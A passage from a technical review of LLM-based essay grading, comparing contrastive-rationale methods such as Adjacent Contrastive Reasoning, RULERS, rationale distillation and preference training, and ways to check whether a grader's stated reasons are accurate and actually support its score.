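The same split appeared on two other answers with the same omission: the first examiner gave them 1 and 2, and the others gave them between 6 and 7. Across the three answers, 22 of the 26 LLMs averaged 5 or more, and none consistently scored as low as the first examiner. On the remaining 12 answers, the examiners agreed almost as well as the three closely studied LLMs did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the LLMs, where 1 is perfect agreement). The study is small, and the researchers deliberately didn't have the examiners agree on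 a standard beforehand. Ordinary rater training might have resolved the dispute, but comparing a score with the next one would not have revealed it.

### Anchoring on the first score

Jin and colleagues say that anchoring and adjustment, a habit of human judgment, inspired their method. It is an odd choice, because Tversky and Kahneman described it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) as a source of error, in which people start from a number, even an irrelevant one, and adjust too little. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65.

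A provisional score is more informative than a number from a spun wheel, but the danger is similar. A grader that considers only the neighbouring scores can't adjust by more than one point, however wrong it was at first. The wording of the questions may also discourage any adjustment, because asking "why should this essay not get a 5?" implies that it shouldn't. If the grader is usually too harsh, it will start too low and then have to explain why the next score up is wrong.

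### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to repeat the comparison after each move until the score beats both its neighbours. This works when the provisional score is too far from the best one, provided there is a single peak. It doesn't help with the five-score example, where a grader that starts at 5 moves to 4 and stops. The number of comparisons also grows with the distance, and if the comparisons are unreliable, the grader may move back and forth between two scores.

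The grader can also search from both ends of the scale. If the two searches stop at the same score and every comparison was correct, the distribution has a single peak and that score is the most likely one. In the five-score example, they stop at 2 and 4, which shows that there is more than one peak. The grader can then compare those two scores directly or pass the essay to a person. When the two searches meet, they have together compared every pair of neighbours at least once. That is only four pairs on a five-point scale, but 60 on the ASAP task scored from 0 to 60.

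If the grader also estimates the odds for each pair of neighbouring scores, an operator can multiply them to compare distant scores. In the example, the odds of a 3 against a 2 are 0.16 to 0.34, and those of a 4 against a 3 are 0.30 to 0.16. Multiplying them gives odds of 0.88 for a 4 against a 2, so the 2 is slightly more likely. The same calculation recovers the whole distribution, so the operator can also use its average to choose the 3. But errors in the estimates multiply too, so this method is safer on a short scale.

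The most thorough fix is to have the grader argue for each score before choosing one. This forces it to consider a 2 even when it favours a 4. The arguments take more text, and a grader can write a vague defence of almost any score, so each argument has to be as specific as a good contrastive rationale. In the Thai case, the argument for a 1 would have to claim that reasoning without the decisive citation is unusable. Even if a grader produced that argument, the regulation wouldn't establish whether the claim was correct, so the examiners would have to decide that and add it to the rubric.

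## Asking for the contrast at the moment of grading

Two published methods make an LLM grader compare a score with its neighbours while it grades. In Jin and colleagues' Adjacent Contrastive Reasoning (ACR), the model writes the comparison before the score, so the comparison can change the score. In RULERS, the comparison comes after the judgments that determine the score, so it can only document the result. Both methods resemble part of the training that human raters already receive.

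### Annotated samples for human raters

The rater materials for the ASAP essays include sample essays with written reasons for their scores. *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation* (Stahl, Nehring and colleagues, 2024) reprints the reasons for one essay's score of 3. In the essay, a student argues that computers can harm people's eyes. The annotator credits the student with a position and a few specific details, criticises the minimal elaboration and the lack of transitions, and ends by calling the essay "sufficiently developed to move into the score point '3' range".

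The note is about halfway to a contrastive rationale. To "move into" a range, an essay has to cross its lower boundary, so the annotator is explaining why this one isn't a 2, without naming that score. The criticisms might also explain why it isn't a 4, but a trainee rater has to make that connection alone.

Stahl and colleagues also gave these samples to an LLM, Mistral-7B. With one annotated essay in the prompt, its average QWK rose from 0.517 to 0.540. QWK rose by an average of 0.06 on seven of the eight ASAP tasks but fell from 0.481 to 0.233 on the task scored from 0 to 60. The prompt included the sample essay, its score and the reason, so the reason may not have contributed to the gain. Giving the model the same samples without the reasons would have tested this.

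An annotated sample shows a grader where experienced people set the boundary between scores on another essay. ACR and RULERS give the model no such example, so it has to work out the boundary from the rubric.

### Adjacent Contrastive Reasoning

ACR takes a single call to the model. The model explains in free text why the essay should not get the next lower score and why it should not get the next higher one, and then gives its score.

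The two comparisons are meant to be with the scores just above and below a provisional score, but the prompt has no field for one. Before it can argue against the neighbouring scores, the model has to choose a score, say a 4, without writing it down. The prompt also contains no invitation to change the score afterwards.

This makes it hard to tell how the contrast affects the result. Each part of an LLM's answer depends on the text before it, and once the model has argued against a 3 and a 5, any final score except a 4 would contradict what it wrote. It could still give a 5 if its argument against that score came out weak. But I suspect most of the effect comes earlier, when the model chooses which two scores to argue against, with the instruction to defend that choice already in its prompt. A model that reasons at length before its visible answer may also try out several scores in that reasoning.

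An operator can't tell these possibilities apart, because the output doesn't include the provisional score. If the model first wrote that score in an added field, and were told in the prompt that the final score could differ, the operator could count how often the score changed and see whether it moved towards the human score.

Given this design, ACR plausibly focuses the model on the boundary and brings out more telling evidence, as Jin and colleagues expect. To explain why an essay isn't a 3, the model has to consider what the rubric requires of a 3, which it wouldn't need to do for general feedback. It is less plausible that ACR corrects errors in both directions, because correcting an error means changing the score, and the model isn't instructed to do that.

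A one-sided variant, ACR-Lower, drops the question about the higher score. The model explains only why the essay deserves more than the next lower score, so it has to look for strengths. The two models tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max, both tended to score too low, and ACR-Lower brought them closer to the human scores than the two-sided version did. With a lenient grader, the same question would probably make the bias worse, and the operator would need to ask about the higher score instead. The operator therefore has to check on human-scored essays whether the model scores too low or too high before choosing which question to ask.

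The prompts also differ in ways unrelated to the number of sides. ACR-Lower requires the model to recall the rubric's description of the lower level, but the two-sided prompt doesn't. Only the plain prompt, the baseline for both, requires at least 100 words. These details could partly explain any differences in results among the three prompts.

### RULERS

Hong and colleagues designed RULERS so that the grader would not reinterpret the rubric for every essay. For each task, an LLM first compiles the rubric into a checklist. For ASAP 2.0, the checklist has 20 items under four traits. One item under organisation is whether the student "Orders reasons in a coherent progression". Compiling the same rubric again can produce a different checklist, so the system stores the first one and reuses it unchanged.

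To grade an essay, a program numbers its sentences and paragraphs, and the model then follows a single prompt:

1. It summarises each paragraph.
2. It rates every checklist item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present).
3. It copies out a set number of quotations for each trait, word for word.
4. It writes a boundary check for each trait.

The trait scores come from the ratings in step 2. For each trait, the system calculates:

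μ = sum of the ratings ÷ (2 × number of items)

The result lies between 0 and 1, and the system maps it onto the trait's scale and rounds it. Suppose a trait has five items and a scale from 1 to 6, and the model rates the items 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The ratings total 6 out of a possible 10, so μ is 0.6 and the trait score is 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4. If the model had given 0 to two of the items it rated 1, the score would have been 3.

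In RULERS, the exact answer to "why a 4 rather than a 3?" is therefore the set of ratings that would have had to be lower. The boundary check in step 4 is separate text that the formula doesn't use. The ratings and the check can agree, as they did for the Seagoing Cowboys essay, where the model used both to criticise the explanation of the evidence. But if the check had included a weakness that none of the ratings reflected, the trait score would have stayed the same.

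A calibration step then converts the trait scores into a score on the human scale. For the Cowboys essay, its input was:

[4, 4, 3, 3, 7.74, 0.85, 0.15, 0]

The first four numbers are the trait scores, and the others are the logarithm of the essay's length, the model's confidence, its uncertainty and an indicator for ties. The boundary text isn't included in any form.

A regression combines these eight numbers, their squares and their products into one value, using weights that Hong and colleagues fitted to 200 human-scored essays. The system then converts that value to a score by rank, so an essay whose value is higher than those of 70% of the 200 essays gets the score 70% of the way up the ranked human scores. Whether an essay gets a 4 or a 3 can therefore depend on its length, or on how many 4s the human raters gave to other essays.

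LabRAI's *Rulers*, the system's published code repository, also keeps the text and the scores apart. It describes a log that holds the boundary justifications, ratings and quotations, with the calibrated scores as a separate output.

The prompt complicates this account by telling the model not to give every trait the same score unless the boundary checks justify it. This is meant to prevent a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences the score for every trait. The instruction implies that the checks could change a score, but they come after the ratings in the prompt, and Hong and colleagues state that they don't override the checklist. The checks could still affect scores indirectly, because the model processes the whole prompt before rating the items and may rate them differently if it has to justify the scores later.

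The published experiments do not show whether that happens. Hong and colleagues removed the fixed checklist, the quotations and the rank matching in turn, but never the boundary checks alone. The system's agreement with human scores is therefore not evidence that contrasting neighbouring scores helps.

### Explaining first or scoring first

Stahl and colleagues tested the order of explanation and score directly, though with ordinary explanations instead of contrasts. They wanted to avoid a failure that earlier researchers had observed, where a model commits to a wrong score and then justifies it. These are the average QWK values for Mistral-7B on the ASAP essays, using the best prompt of each type:

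| What the model wrote | Average QWK |
|---|---|
| Score only | 0.529 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.513 |
| Explanation, then score | 0.533 |
| Score, then feedback | 0.517 |
| Feedback, then score | 0.527 |

Explaining first gave a QWK 0.020 higher than explaining afterwards, which seems to support the idea that order matters. But explaining afterwards also gave a QWK 0.016 lower than giving only a score (first two rows). An explanation that comes after the score can't have changed it, so this difference must come from something else, such as the wording of the prompts or the rubric, which the score-only prompt left out. If such details can shift QWK by 0.016, a gain of 0.020 is weak evidence for explaining first. Explaining first also gave a QWK only 0.004 higher than giving no explanation.

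Mistral-7B is also a small, old model. In a newer experiment, Jin and colleagues trained a model with nine billion parameters by rewarding it for scores close to the human ones. The version that wrote feedback before the score reached a QWK of 0.8043, and the version that wrote only the score reached 0.8036. In a separate comparison, training the model to use the ACR format added only 0.003.

The feedback got worse during this training. On one task, the share of quality checks it passed fell from 0.640 to 0.433, while QWK rose above 0.83. Jin and colleagues think the model may have used the feedback as a reasoning step at first, then learned to predict the score directly from the essay. If so, text that comes before a score does not necessarily affect it, and the position of a contrast shows only that it could have influenced the score.

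It is no clearer whether reasoning helps models without such training. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe the evidence as mixed, and *Autorubric*, their toolkit for grading with rubrics, leaves reasoning as a setting for the user to adjust.

None of these experiments compares writing the neighbour contrast before the score with writing the same contrast after it. A simple test would be to change the ACR prompt to put the score first. If agreement with human scores stayed the same, writing the contrast first would have no benefit, and any gain over the plain prompt would have to come from the instructions.

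### Describing the foil and quoting the essay

A model needs a description of what a 5 requires before it can properly contrast a 4 with a 5. The excerpt of the RULERS checklist that Hong and colleagues published describes the traits only at levels 2, 4 and 6, though it is abridged and the full version may describe the levels in between. If it doesn't, that could explain why the boundary check on the Cowboys essay's claim ruled out a 6 instead of a 5, since 6 would be the next level with a description. ACR-Lower's instruction to recall the lower level's description is a sensible precaution against this kind of mistake.

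The layout of the answer also matters. RULERS puts both sides of the contrast into one short text per trait, and in the published examples the model never explicitly addressed the lower score. If the answer had a separate field for each neighbour, including the foil's score, a program could reject any answer that left one out.

RULERS requires quotations to support the traits and checklist ratings, but the four published boundary checks contain none. Anyone who wants to know which sentence keeps an essay from a 5 has to look through the evidence for that trait and guess. The prompt could instead require a quotation for each side of the contrast. This would work better for spelling, where a mistake fits in a short quotation, than for organisation, where a problem may only show over several paragraphs. For items that a single sentence can't settle, RULERS already accepts a passage from a paragraph,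 or a short diagnosis of the whole essay with supporting quotations.

The reason for withholding a higher score is often that the student left something out, such as an explanation or a counterargument, so there may be nothing to quote. In these cases, the model could quote the place where the missing material belongs, and a reader could check that it is missing.

### One call or several

ACR handles the whole essay in one call, so an early impression can affect both comparisons. Rao and Callison-Burch use a separate call for each criterion, which keeps the judgment of one criterion out of the prompt for the next. Their toolkit also requires a reason for every verdict, which in their experiments was one or two sentences citing evidence.

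They tested this set-up on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with Gemini 3 Flash as the grader. On the four criteria with ordered levels, its verdict matched the reference label in only 38% to 58% of cases, but was within one level in 85% to 93%. Separate calls and compulsory reasons evidently don't stop the grader from confusing adjacent levels. The toolkit already has a field for the reason, so it would be easy to ask for a contrast with the neighbouring levels there instead and rerun the test.

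Other researchers have used several model calls to compare the essay with other essays. In *LCES*, Shibata and Miyamura (2025) gave a model a rubric and two essays and had it write a brief justification, then decide which essay deserved the higher score or whether they tied. A single comparison only ranks the two essays, so a grader needs more information to turn the results into scores.

*Rank-Then-Score* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares the essay with two reference essays, each in both orders, making four comparisons. A model trained for scoring then chooses from a narrowed set of possible scores. Several scores therefore remain possible until the last step, whereas ACR starts from one provisional score that the model never writes down. *Rank-Then-Score* also needs more model calls than ACR and requires reference essays with reliable scores.

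### The cost in tokens

The cost of an LLM grader depends largely on the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With GPT-4o-mini on ASAP 2.0, Hong and colleagues measured an average of 4,812 tokens per essay for RULERS, 1,421 for a direct prompt for one score, and 5,774 for a method that scores each trait in separate calls. Checklists aren't necessarily expensive. CheckEval, which has the model answer short checklist questions, used 1,255.

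The contrasts account for very little of the cost of running RULERS. The four published boundary checks total 49 words, or well under 100 tokens. Most of the rest comes from the essay, the checklist, the evidence rules and the model's ratings and quotations. Adding contrasts of that length to the direct prompt would increase its cost by less than a tenth, so an operator could try them without adopting the rest of the system.

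## Contrasting rationales as training data for graders

Unlike prompting for a contrast, training changes the model itself. It takes thousands of example rationales, though, and essay datasets mostly contain scores without reasons, so researchers have an LLM write the reasons. Each training essay already has a human score, which they can tell the LLM to explain. They could also have it defend a neighbouring score that the essay didn't get, which would give the grader an example of a wrong rationale to learn from.

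### Explaining a known score

RaDME, the system Do and colleagues used to produce the rationales for the story about patience, takes the simplest approach. It is a form of distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate examples written by a large "teacher" model. The teacher, a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters, gets the writing task, the essay and the human score for each trait, and writes one sentence explaining each score. Its prompt gives the range of each scale but no rubric. The student, about a ninetieth of the teacher's size, learns to write a trait's score and then the reason. After training, it grades new essays without the teacher.

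The teacher needed the human scores because it graded poorly on its own, with an average QWK across traits of only 0.401. Giving it the scores also improved its rationales. In an automatic evaluation of 100 samples, an LLM rated them more coherent, accurate, complete and specific than the ones it wrote without the scores.

The student's rationales compared well with the teacher's. GPT-4o judged 1,000 pairs and found the student's rationale at least as accurate in 66.7% of them and at least as relevant in 62.5%. It rated both rationales poor in about 9%. But GPT-4o also knew the score and was asked which rationale explained it better. Neither evaluation tested whether a rationale would have fitted the next score equally well.

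Learning to write rationales also seemed to improve the student's scoring. Its average QWK was 0.711, against 0.664 for the same model trained without rationales, which is a weak baseline. The best earlier model trained only on scores had reached 0.705, 0.006 lower than the student.

Do and colleagues also tried having the student model write the reason before the score, and QWK fell to 0.682. They think that settling the score first gives the explanation a fixed score to match. In the better version, the reason follows the score and so cannot affect it, which means any benefit must come from what the student model learned in training.

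### Grading from the rationale alone

*Rationale Behind Essay Scores* (Chu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses rationales differently, as input to a scoring model. In its system, RMTS, an LLM is given the essay and the rubric for one trait, but not the human score, and writes an assessment. A small trained model then predicts the scores from the essay and the assessments. With GPT-3.5 as the writer and T5 as the scorer, both now old models, average QWK rose from 0.695 to 0.708. On a smaller dataset, GPT-3.5's rationales improved four of the five scorers tested and made the fifth worse.

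In that experiment, Chu and colleagues hid the essays and trained the scorers on the rationales alone. On nearly every trait, most scorers kept more than 80% of the QWK they had reached from the essays. One model, Pegasus, kept only 40–50%. The rationales therefore contained much of the information a scorer needs.

It is less clear how much of that information separates neighbouring scores. A rationale that reveals only whether an essay is weak, middling or strong would often get the scorer within a point, and QWK penalises one-point errors lightly. Exact agreement on neighbouring scores would be a better measure. Running the same test on RaDME's training rationales would show even less, because a teacher given the score can reveal it through a warm or disapproving tone without citing any evidence.

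### A teacher can argue for any score

Do and colleagues published two sets of rationales by the same teacher for the patience story. In one, the teacher explained the human scores. In the other, it chose the scores itself, and on all four traits it landed one point away from the human score. The table compares its rationales for two of them:

| Trait | Explaining the human score | Explaining its own score |
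|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 2: "failing to provide a clear conclusion" | 3: "attempts to tell a story with a clear beginning and end" |
| Conventions | 4: "some control over grammar, spelling, and punctuation", but "noticeable errors" | 3: "several grammatical errors", but "some control over basic sentence structure" |

The rationales for organisation conflict over whether the story has a proper ending. For conventions, the teacher makes nearly the same two observations each time but reverses their order, so the rationale for a 4 opens with the strength and the one for a 3 opens with the errors.

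This is only one essay, and the teacher wasn't deliberately given a false score, but it shows why rationales like these teach the boundaries between scores poorly. A student can learn from them what a 3 usually sounds like without learning what makes an essay a 3. Asking the teacher to contrast the 3 with a 2 and a 4 would not be enough to fix this, because a teacher that can defend either of two scores can also write a contrast that supports either one.

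### Favouring words that depend on the answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, used a wrong answer as a contrast when generating each rationale. They had examined 100 rationales that GPT-3 wrote for yes/no questions and found that 42% added no information beyond the question and 37% didn't justify the answer. A model can easily write sentences that fit the topic regardless of the answer.

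Their remedy is to run the teacher twice for each word, once with the right answer in its prompt and once with a wrong answer. (Strictly, the method works on tokens, which can be parts of words.) For a candidate next word t, they calculate:

G(t) = log[P(t | right answer) ÷ P(t | wrong answer)]

Both probabilities also depend on the question and on the rationale so far. The teacher then outputs the word with the highest value of log P(t | right answer) + G(t). To be chosen, a word has to be likely under the right answer and clearly less likely under the wrong one.

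Suppose an essay's human score is 4, the wrong answer is a 3, and the rationale so far reads "The evidence is". These probabilities are invented:

| Next word | P if the score is 4 | P if the score is 3 | G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relevant | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 | −1.02 |
| adequate | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.39 | −0.22 |

For "adequate", G is log(0.20 ÷ 0.05), or 1.39. Adding log 0.20, which is −1.61, gives −0.22. Ordinary decoding would choose "relevant" because it is the more likely word given a score of 4. But "relevant" is almost as likely given a score of 3, so "adequate" gets the higher total under the formula.

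In the original experiments, human annotators judged that 48% of ordinary rationales supported the answer. The figure rose to 58% when the comparison prompt had a blank in place of an answer, and to 63% when it had a wrong answer. With only 100 rationales, the rise from 58% to 63% could be chance, but using a wrong answer also scored higher than using a blank on an automatic measure across four sets of questions. This is the best evidence among these methods that a specific foil improves a rationale, but it comes from question answering, where "yes" and "no" call for very different explanations.

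To adapt the method to scores, one would use k−1 as the wrong answer for an essay with a human score of k, then k+1 in a separate run. The runs have to be separate because, for an essay with a score of 4, a word that helps rule out a 3, such as "adequate", might be even more likely for a 5.

The contrast between neighbouring scores may be too weak for this to work well. If the teacher would write nearly the same thing about a 3 and a 4, G is close to zero for most words, and the formula falls back on the ordinary choice. The words that do change may be the least useful, such as the number "4", which depends on the score more than any other word, and "adequate", which is the rubric's own label for a 4. A rationale built from such words would only restate the score, so the teacher would also have to quote the essay.

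The formula doesn't measure factual accuracy either. In one published example, the question is whether a dozen pickles are good for easing hypertension, and the right answer is no. The rationale gives a recommended daily sodium intake of 2,400 mg and puts the pickles at about 0.5 g of sodium. That is only a fifth of the recommended intake, so the figures do little to support the answer.

Wang and colleagues also trained directly on rationales for wrong answers. Their student model writes a rationale before its answer, but it can learn to answer from the question alone. To discourage this, they had the teacher model write a rationale for a wrong answer, then trained the student to give that answer when shown that rationale. The student's answers then followed its own rationales more closely, while its accuracy stayed about the same.

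A grader could be trained the same way, learning to give the same essay a 3 after a rationale for a 3 and a 4 after a rationale for a 4. The rationale would have to come before the score, unlike in RaDME. This training would probably make the score depend on the rationale without making the score more accurate, because a grader that follows its rationales will also follow bad ones.

### Learning from a rejected rationale

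Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, trained a judge called Con-J on pairs of opposed judgments. Con-J reads a question and two answers, writes a rationale and names the better answer. To collect judgments on both sides, Ye and colleagues sampled the untrained model eight times. They also told it in one prompt that the first answer was better and in another that the second was. The model argues for whichever answer the hint favours, so a false hint reliably produces an argument for the wrong side.

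They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of texts for the same prompt, making the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO measures this change against a frozen copy of the original model, so it needs no separate model to score the texts.

These are the percentages of cases in which each version chose the better answer:

| Version | Text creation | Mathematics | Code |
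|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Imitating correct judgments only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| DPO without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J (DPO with hints) | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

Imitation barely helped, and Ye and colleagues think this is because correct judgments share so much of their wording. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" can be right for one pair of answers and wrong for the next, so a model can learn the phrase without learning when it applies. Rationales for a 3 and a 4 share even more wording. DPO automatically solves part of this problem. If two texts open with the same words, those words are equally likely in both and cancel out, so training acts on what comes after the texts diverge.

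However, the rationales may not have caused the gain, because a version of Con-J trained only to name the better answer was about as accurate. Rationales did help when Ye and colleagues padded every preferred answer in the training data with repetition. In test cases where the better answer was shorter, the version with rationales was right 58.7% of the time and the version without them 47.1%. That could matter for essays, since human scores also tend to rise with length.

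Although Con-J was trained on contrasting pairs of rationales, it could also reach the right verdict with a rationale that didn't contrast the answers or support its choice. One question was how many metres a day soldiers had to build to finish a line on time. The first answer was 700 and the second was 475, which was correct. Con-J chose the second, but its rationale described the first as "straightforward and accurate" and the second as also correct.

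For a grader, the preferred text would be a rationale for the human score k, and the rejected text a rationale for k−1 or k+1. For the Seagoing Cowboys essay, which human raters gave a 4, these rejected rationales (both invented) would do:

> This is a 3 rather than a 4 because misspellings such as "defineatly" and "oppurtunity" amount to accumulated errors.

> This is a 5 rather than a 4 because the quotation from the source is appropriate evidence for the student's claim.

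Each rationale cites real evidence and a real clause of the rubric. The grader has to learn that a given set of misspellings counts as "some" errors, and that a given quotation makes the evidence adequate but no better.

DPO makes the whole rejected text less likely, including the true parts. If misspellings appeared only in rejected rationales, the grader might learn not to mention them. A two-sided preferred rationale reduces this risk because it cites the same misspellings as the reason the essay isn't a 5. The preferred and rejected texts then cite the same evidence but place the essay on different sides of the score boundary.

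Essays close to a boundary are harder to use. If one rater gave a 3 and another a 4, the rejected rationale may be as good as the preferred one. Keeping only the essays that two raters agreed on would remove many bad pairs, but also many of the borderline essays that the grader has most to learn from.

Rejected rationales can also come from the student model itself instead of from false hints. *QCRD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) sampled them from earlier versions of the student at a high temperature. Compared with ordinary distillation, this raised the larger student's accuracy by 0.2 to 3.5 percentage points on four reasoning datasets. A grader's own mistakes are mostly one point off, so this approach would supply many neighbouring-score rationales without prompting for them, and they would reflect mistakes the grader really makes.

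### Contrasting two texts instead of two scores

Contrastive reasoning calibration compares one piece of writing with another. Li, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 11*, used it to rate emotions in short texts, including a task with four levels of intensity. They trained a model on random pairs of texts to describe how the two differed in an emotion such as anger, and then to rate both. To rate a new text, they had the model compare it with seven random training texts, one at a time, and used the most frequent rating.

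The method made the intensity ratings slightly worse, lowering their correlation with human ratings from 0.845 to 0.828. Li and colleagues examined errors on the related task of detecting whether an emotion was present. Many involved borderline cases of anger, where a comparison with another text could easily sway the model.

A version for neighbouring scores would pair each training essay scored k with one that human raters scored k−1 or k+1, and the model would describe what separates them. For a new essay, the grader would need a provisional score before it could choose the comparisons. Even then, the model would be explaining why one essay is better than another, and two essays with neighbouring scores can differ in many ways unrelated to the boundary between those scores.

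The same study contains the closest test of wrong scores as training material. Li, Sun and Liang took correct sets of ratings, changed one or more ratings in each at random, and used the altered sets as the rejected texts in DPO. On a four-level scale, a random wrong rating is one level off between a third and two-thirds of the time, so many of the altered ratings were one level from the correct ones. The correlation rose from 0.845 to 0.846, a negligible gain that the researchers describe as a significant positive effect. More than 90% of the remaining errors for sadness were one level off.

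Con-J's gains were probably larger because its base model had learned almost nothing from imitation, while the emotion model had already learned the scale from human ratings. Essay graders usually resemble the emotion model, because thousands of human-scored essays are available for ordinary training. However, the test had no rationales, so it doesn't show whether a reasoned argument for the wrong score would teach more than the wrong score alone.

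### Has anyone trained on neighbouring-score rationales?

No published study appears to have tested any of these adaptations by training a grader on pairs of rationales, one for the human score and one for an adjacent score.

*Calibrating LLMs with Preference Optimization on Thought Trees for Generating Rationale* (2024), by Li, Xu and colleagues, applies preference training to scoring rationales. Its stated aim was to match graders that output only a score, which earlier rationale-writing systems had failed to do. The researchers had LLMs assess answers to science questions through a branching series of judgments, a "thought tree", and built preference pairs from different paths through the tree. QWK improved by 38% over earlier work, and both human evaluators and LLMs preferred the new rationales. Some rejected paths may well end at a neighbouring score, but there is no mention in the abstract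 of choosing pairs for that reason, so the result supports preference training on rationales in general.

A fair test of the neighbouring-score version would compare three graders trained on the same essays. The first would learn to imitate rationales for the human score. The second would be trained with DPO on pairs that differ only in the score, and the third with DPO on pairs that include a full rationale for each score. If the second and third agreed equally well with the human scores, the rationales would not have improved agreement, just as rationales did not improve Con-J's accuracy.

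The test should also check the grader's probabilities. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on a four-billion-parameter model. For classification tasks, its DPO pairs used randomly chosen wrong labels as the rejected answers. The model's confidence predicted its correctness less well after DPO than after ordinary supervised training on the same data. Using neighbouring scores as the rejected answers could make this worse, because DPO would raise the probability of a 4 relative to a 3 even for an essay that only just earned the 4. An operator who wants to average over the possible scores, or multiply the odds between neighbours, needs probabilities that still reflect how close the decision was.

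Jin and colleagues proposed Adjacent Contrastive Reasoning but left it out of their own trained grader, both in training and in use. They suggest that training on a particular task may reduce the need for such guidance, because the model learns from data how essays map to scores. Their results fit that view, since training a model to use the contrastive format produced a negligible gain.

During training, Jin and colleagues' model writes eight answers for each essay, each with feedback and a score, and the reward falls in proportion to the score's distance from the human score. When some answers give a 3 and others a 4, the model learns to favour whichever is closer, so it already learns from rival explanations with neighbouring scores, although none of them has to mention the other score. This reward produced accurate scores, but the feedback deteriorated until the researchers rewarded its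 quality separately. Training on pairs of rationales with neighbouring scores could fail in the same way if the grader can tell the preferred text from the rejected one by its score alone.

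## Checking whether a rationale is true and whether it explains the score

A rationale can misdescribe the essay. It can also describe the essay accurately without giving a reason to prefer the assigned score to the next one. And it can justify the right score well even though something else led the grader to that score. Each failure needs its own test, and passing one test is little evidence that a rationale would pass the others.

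### Is it true of the response?

Quotations are the easiest claims to check. A program can search the essay for the quoted words, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. If it finds no match, it can reject the rationale or request another. RULERS makes this search easy because it numbers the essay's sentences and calls for word-for-word quotations.

Models still misquote often. Jin and colleagues assessed feedback with a checklist of 166 yes/no items, about 21 for each ASAP task, and had an LLM decide each item separately. On one task, a model they had trained to write better feedback passed 87% of the checks. But only 42% of its feedback passed the item on accurate quotation, up from 37% before training, and 48% passed the item on correcting language errors accurately. A high overall pass rate can hide frequent misquotation, which a simple program would catch.

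The program has to be neither too strict nor too loose. Two models quoted a misspelling in one ASAP essay as "depress ful", and another quoted it as "depressful". A strict search would reject one version because of a space. A looser search would accept both, but it might also accept a quotation that left out the word "not".

The search also has to cover the right text. One model's comment on the same essay quoted the remark that a hibiscus is "strong enough to survive the cold", which comes from the story rather than the student's essay. The quotation is accurate, but the model attributed it to the grandmother instead of the mother, who said it.

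Even an accurate quotation from the student may not support the grader's claim. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had LLMs grade high-school students' mathematics exam answers. One student wrote "By the Law of Cosines" and then stated that the three sides of a triangle were equal, without showing the algebra. Gemini 3 Pro quoted those words as a sign that the student had done the algebra and gave the answer 14 out of 14, while the expert gave it 9. Searching the answer for the quotation would not reveal that the inference was too generous, because the student did write those words.

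Some claims in a rationale can't be checked by searching the essay for a phrase. A grader can quote a piece of slang to support "the tone is too casual", but whether the claim is true depends on the rest of the essay. Claims about organisation, or about what the student left out, also depend on the whole essay. A person or another model has to judge these claims, and narrow questions seem to help. On 136 pairs of feedback texts, GPT-5.5 agreed with two human evaluators about which text was better 91.9% of the time when it used Jin and colleagues' checklist, and 78.7% of the time when it chose between the two without it.

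A third method measured how similar the feedback was to the rubric's wording. It agreed with the evaluators only 54.4% of the time, little better than chance, because feedback can sound like the rubric and still be wrong about the essay. The evaluators were engineers rather than teachers, so these figures show agreement with careful readers who were not trained raters.

### Does it support this score rather than the next?

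A second model can check whether an explanation fits its verdict. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, used one to check LLM graders that decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met a given criterion. The second model read the answer, the criterion, the explanation and the verdict. It accepted a verdict of "true" only if the explanation supported every part of the criterion, and "false" if the explanation identified at least one part that the answer failed to meet. It rejected explanations that were too vague to support either verdict.

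The auditor was more lenient with scores from 0 to 10. It was instructed to "allow small reasonable variation" and accepted any score that reasonably summed up the explanation. An explanation that fits a 6 and a 7 equally well would therefore pass with either score. This makes sense for a general audit, but it would not catch a contrastive rationale that fails to justify one score over its neighbour.

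The true-or-false version could be adapted to neighbouring scores, because each boundary is a true-or-false question. A grader that gives an essay a 4 claims that "at least a 4" is true and "at least a 5" is false. Under Zhang and colleagues' rules, one unmet requirement is enough to rule out the 5, but the rationale for "at least a 4" has to cover everything a 4 requires.

The invented rationale for giving the Seagoing Cowboys essay a 4 would pass the comparison with a 5, because it cites misspellings that keep the essay from being "generally free of most errors". It would fail the comparison with a 3, because it mentions the essay's evidence but not its organisation. Failing it for that may be too strict under a holistic rubric, which lets raters weigh strengths against weaknesses, but the audit would still show how much of the case for a 4 the rationale had left out.

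A simpler adaptation is to show the auditor the same rationale three times, with a score of 3, 4 and 5, and accept it only if it passes with the 4 and fails with the other two. The vague justification invented for the same essay would be rejected, because its comments fit all three scores. The operator would first have to remove mentions of the score from the text, along with rubric labels such as "adequate" that reveal it.

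Zhang and colleagues also found that in seven of the eight combinations of models and subjects they tested, explanations fitted the verdict better when the grader wrote them afterwards. A grader that has already given its verdict can write an explanation to fit it, so a good result in this kind of audit is no evidence that the explanation affected the score.

### Matching a model's reasons to human reasons

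Another approach is to check whether the grader noticed what a human expert noticed. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used cases where an expert chose the better of two chatbot answers and explained why. An LLM split each explanation into three to seven separate reasons. The model being tested listed its own reasons, most important first, before giving its verdict.

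Another LLM compared the two lists and gave each pair of reasons a match score, sᵢⱼ, from 0 to 1. Each reason could belong to only one pair, so a model couldn't match several expert reasons with one broad remark. Wang and colleagues took the pairing with the highest total and calculated:

rationale consistency = average over all cases of (highest total of sᵢⱼ ÷ number of expert reasons)

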